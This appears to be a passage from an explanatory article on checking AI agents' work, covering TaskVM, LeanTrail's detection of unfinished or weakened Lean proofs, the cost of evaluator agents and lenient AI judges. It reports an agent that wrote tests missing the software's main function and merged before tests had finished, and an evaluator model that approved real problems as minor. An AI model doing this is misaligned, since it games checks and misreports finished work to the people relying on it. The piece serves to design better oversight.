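On 36 benchmark tasks, TaskVM met more of the users' conditions than agents that worked from a list of steps, but it used more computation. Yang and colleagues then had 37 people use both TaskVM and an ordinary chat interface. Both interfaces replayed runs with the same outcome, so better work by the agent couldn't explain a difference in opinion. Participants trusted the agent significantly more with TaskVM and felt more able to recover from errors. TaskVM shows users whether they can undo an action, can only compensate for it, or can do neither.

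Fourteen participants later returned to try TaskVM with a live model on tasks they had written themselves. They used the recovery functions and asked for more of them. The outcomes in the main study were identical, however, so the extra trust came from the interface and is justified only if the verifier's judgments are reliable.

### Finished work on the wrong item

An agent can also complete an item that doesn't match what the user wanted. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem in mathematics. Lean, a language mathematicians use to write proofs that a computer can check, accepts a project with unfinished proofs if the gaps contain the placeholder `sorry`. Even a finished proof can be about a weaker statement than the theorem in the original paper.

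The researchers' program, LeanTrail, checks for both problems separately. For each theorem, lemma or definition in a paper, it selects up to 20 candidates from the Lean project by comparing words and names, and a language model judges whether one of them means the same as the original. Another part of the program checks every result the proof depends on for `sorry`. The model never sees the result of this check, so it can match the wrong statement but can't mark an unfinished proof as finished.

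LeanTrail combines the answers into one of five states. The last column shows how two human annotators classified 98 items from three projects.

| State | Meaning | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Formalized | The statement matches and the proof is complete | 7 |
| Statement only | The statement matches, but LeanTrail can't confirm a complete proof | 5 |
| Partial | The closest statement differs in an important way | 23 |
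| Blueprint only | The item matches an entry in the project's written plan, but not the Lean code | 13 |
| Missing | LeanTrail finds no match | 50 |

In one project, the paper's Theorem 1 requires a single constant that works in every case. The Lean version is weaker because it allows the constant to change from case to case, so LeanTrail labels it "Partial". Lemma 7 from the same paper has a faithful Lean statement, but its proof depends on unfinished work elsewhere. A simple progress count could treat both as done.

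LeanTrail assigned the correct state to 91.8% of items with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. Always answering "Missing" would have been correct for 51% of items. The test can't show whether the search for unfinished proofs works, because the annotators took that information from the same search.

To apply this method to a to-do list, a harness would match each part of the user's request to the items that cover it. A model could judge whether an item covers what the user asked for, and a test would determine whether the work was done. The matching would show which parts of the request have no item, which can't be learned from counting ticks.

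### The price of a check

Checking takes time and tokens that the agent could spend on the work. In a follow-up from March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic compared a single agent with a team made up of a planner, a builder and an evaluator that clicks through the running application. Both built a program for making simple video games. The team cost more than 20 times as much, but its game was playable, while the characters in the single agent's game didn't respond to the controls. Besides the evaluator, the team had the advantages of a planner and a far larger budget.

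The engineer used Claude Opus 4.5 for that comparison, then simplified the design for Opus 4.6. In the simpler design, the evaluator checked the work at the end of the run instead of after every stage. The engineer called the evaluator "unnecessary overhead" on tasks the newer model could do reliably alone, but it still helped on harder ones. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without recording any sound. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so fewer tasks may now need such a check.

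Not every check is this expensive. Anthropic describes the cost of the small model behind `/goal` as typically negligible, and running existing tests may cost almost nothing. The harness can also limit expensive checks to items where a mistake would be serious. For the web shop, comparing all the customer records before switching providers is easy to justify, but a full inspection of the updated documentation probably isn't.

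### Tests that leave out the main thing

A test catches only the faults that its author thought to look for, and the author is often the agent. In *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026), a developer describes a project with 154 tests, none of which covered the main thing the software was meant to do. Claude had followed the instruction to write tests for every new behaviour.

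The same agent also merged changes before any tests had finished. The project's rules blocked a merge if a required check had failed, but no check had failed yet when the agent merged. A harness should therefore wait for a test to pass, because a test that hasn't failed may not have run.

A course from Anthropic recommends writing the test first when fixing a bug. The agent reproduces the bug in a test, runs the test, and confirms that it fails for the expected reason. Before asking for the fix, the user saves the test and prevents the agent from editing it, so the agent can't make it pass by weakening it. Anthropic calls the passing test proof that the bug is gone, but this is true at most for the situations the test covers.

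Agreeing on the tests before the work starts can make them more complete. In the three-agent design, the builder and the evaluator had to agree on what "done" meant for each stage before the builder wrote any code. One stage, a level editor for the game maker, had 27 criteria. But both agents worked from the planner's description, so if it left out something the user needed, their tests could easily omit it too.

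### Judges that approve too easily

A second model that checks the work may be as lenient as the agent. An engineer at Anthropic found that Claude was a poor tester at first. It tested superficially, and when it did find a real problem, it would decide that the problem was minor and approve the work. Over several rounds, the engineer checked its logs for judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, until its grades were reasonable. It still missed bugs in deeply nested features.

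The engineer still prefers a separate evaluator, because making it sceptical was much easier than making the builder critical of its own work. In LongHorizon-Harness, the auditor normally runs on the same model as the executor, so the two may miss the same errors. A fresh context keeps the auditor from inheriting the executor's reasoning but doesn't make it more capable.

The two judges in LeanTrail had nearly the same accuracy but made different mistakes. With GPT-6 Sol, LeanTrail never reported more coverage than the annotators had found, but it recognized only 52.4% of the finished items. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, it recognized 85.7%, but 17.9% of the items it called finished weren't. These rates come from repeated runs on only seven finished items, so they could be quite different on a larger set.

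In a harness, a stricter judge would let fewer false ticks through but would more often send the agent back to redo finished work. Strictness seems better for moving customer records, where a false tick might lock a customer out of their account. For a minor change of wording, it may just waste money. Venturim and colleagues recommend that a person confirm every "Formalized" label before relying on it.

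### Work without a test

Programs can't mark some work, such as web design, as right or wrong. To make judgments of web pages more consistent, Anthropic's engineer wrote criteria for design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and gave the evaluator examples of scored pages. Scores generally rose over 5 to 15 attempts before levelling off. But the engineer regularly preferred an attempt from the middle of a run to the last one, so the scores only partly matched the engineer's own taste.

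Criteria can also change the work they are used to judge. Including the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" made the designs more alike. A judge may be unable to perceive what it has to assess. Claude, for example, could test the buttons in a music program but couldn't hear the music.

For such items, a harness can check the parts that have a clear answer and leave the rest to a person. When the web shop's agent updates the documentation, a program could run every code example and confirm that the old provider's name no longer appears. A person would still have to judge whether a new employee would understand the text, so the agent could mark the item as ready for review and let the user tick it. Neither TodoWrite nor `update_plan` offers such a status.
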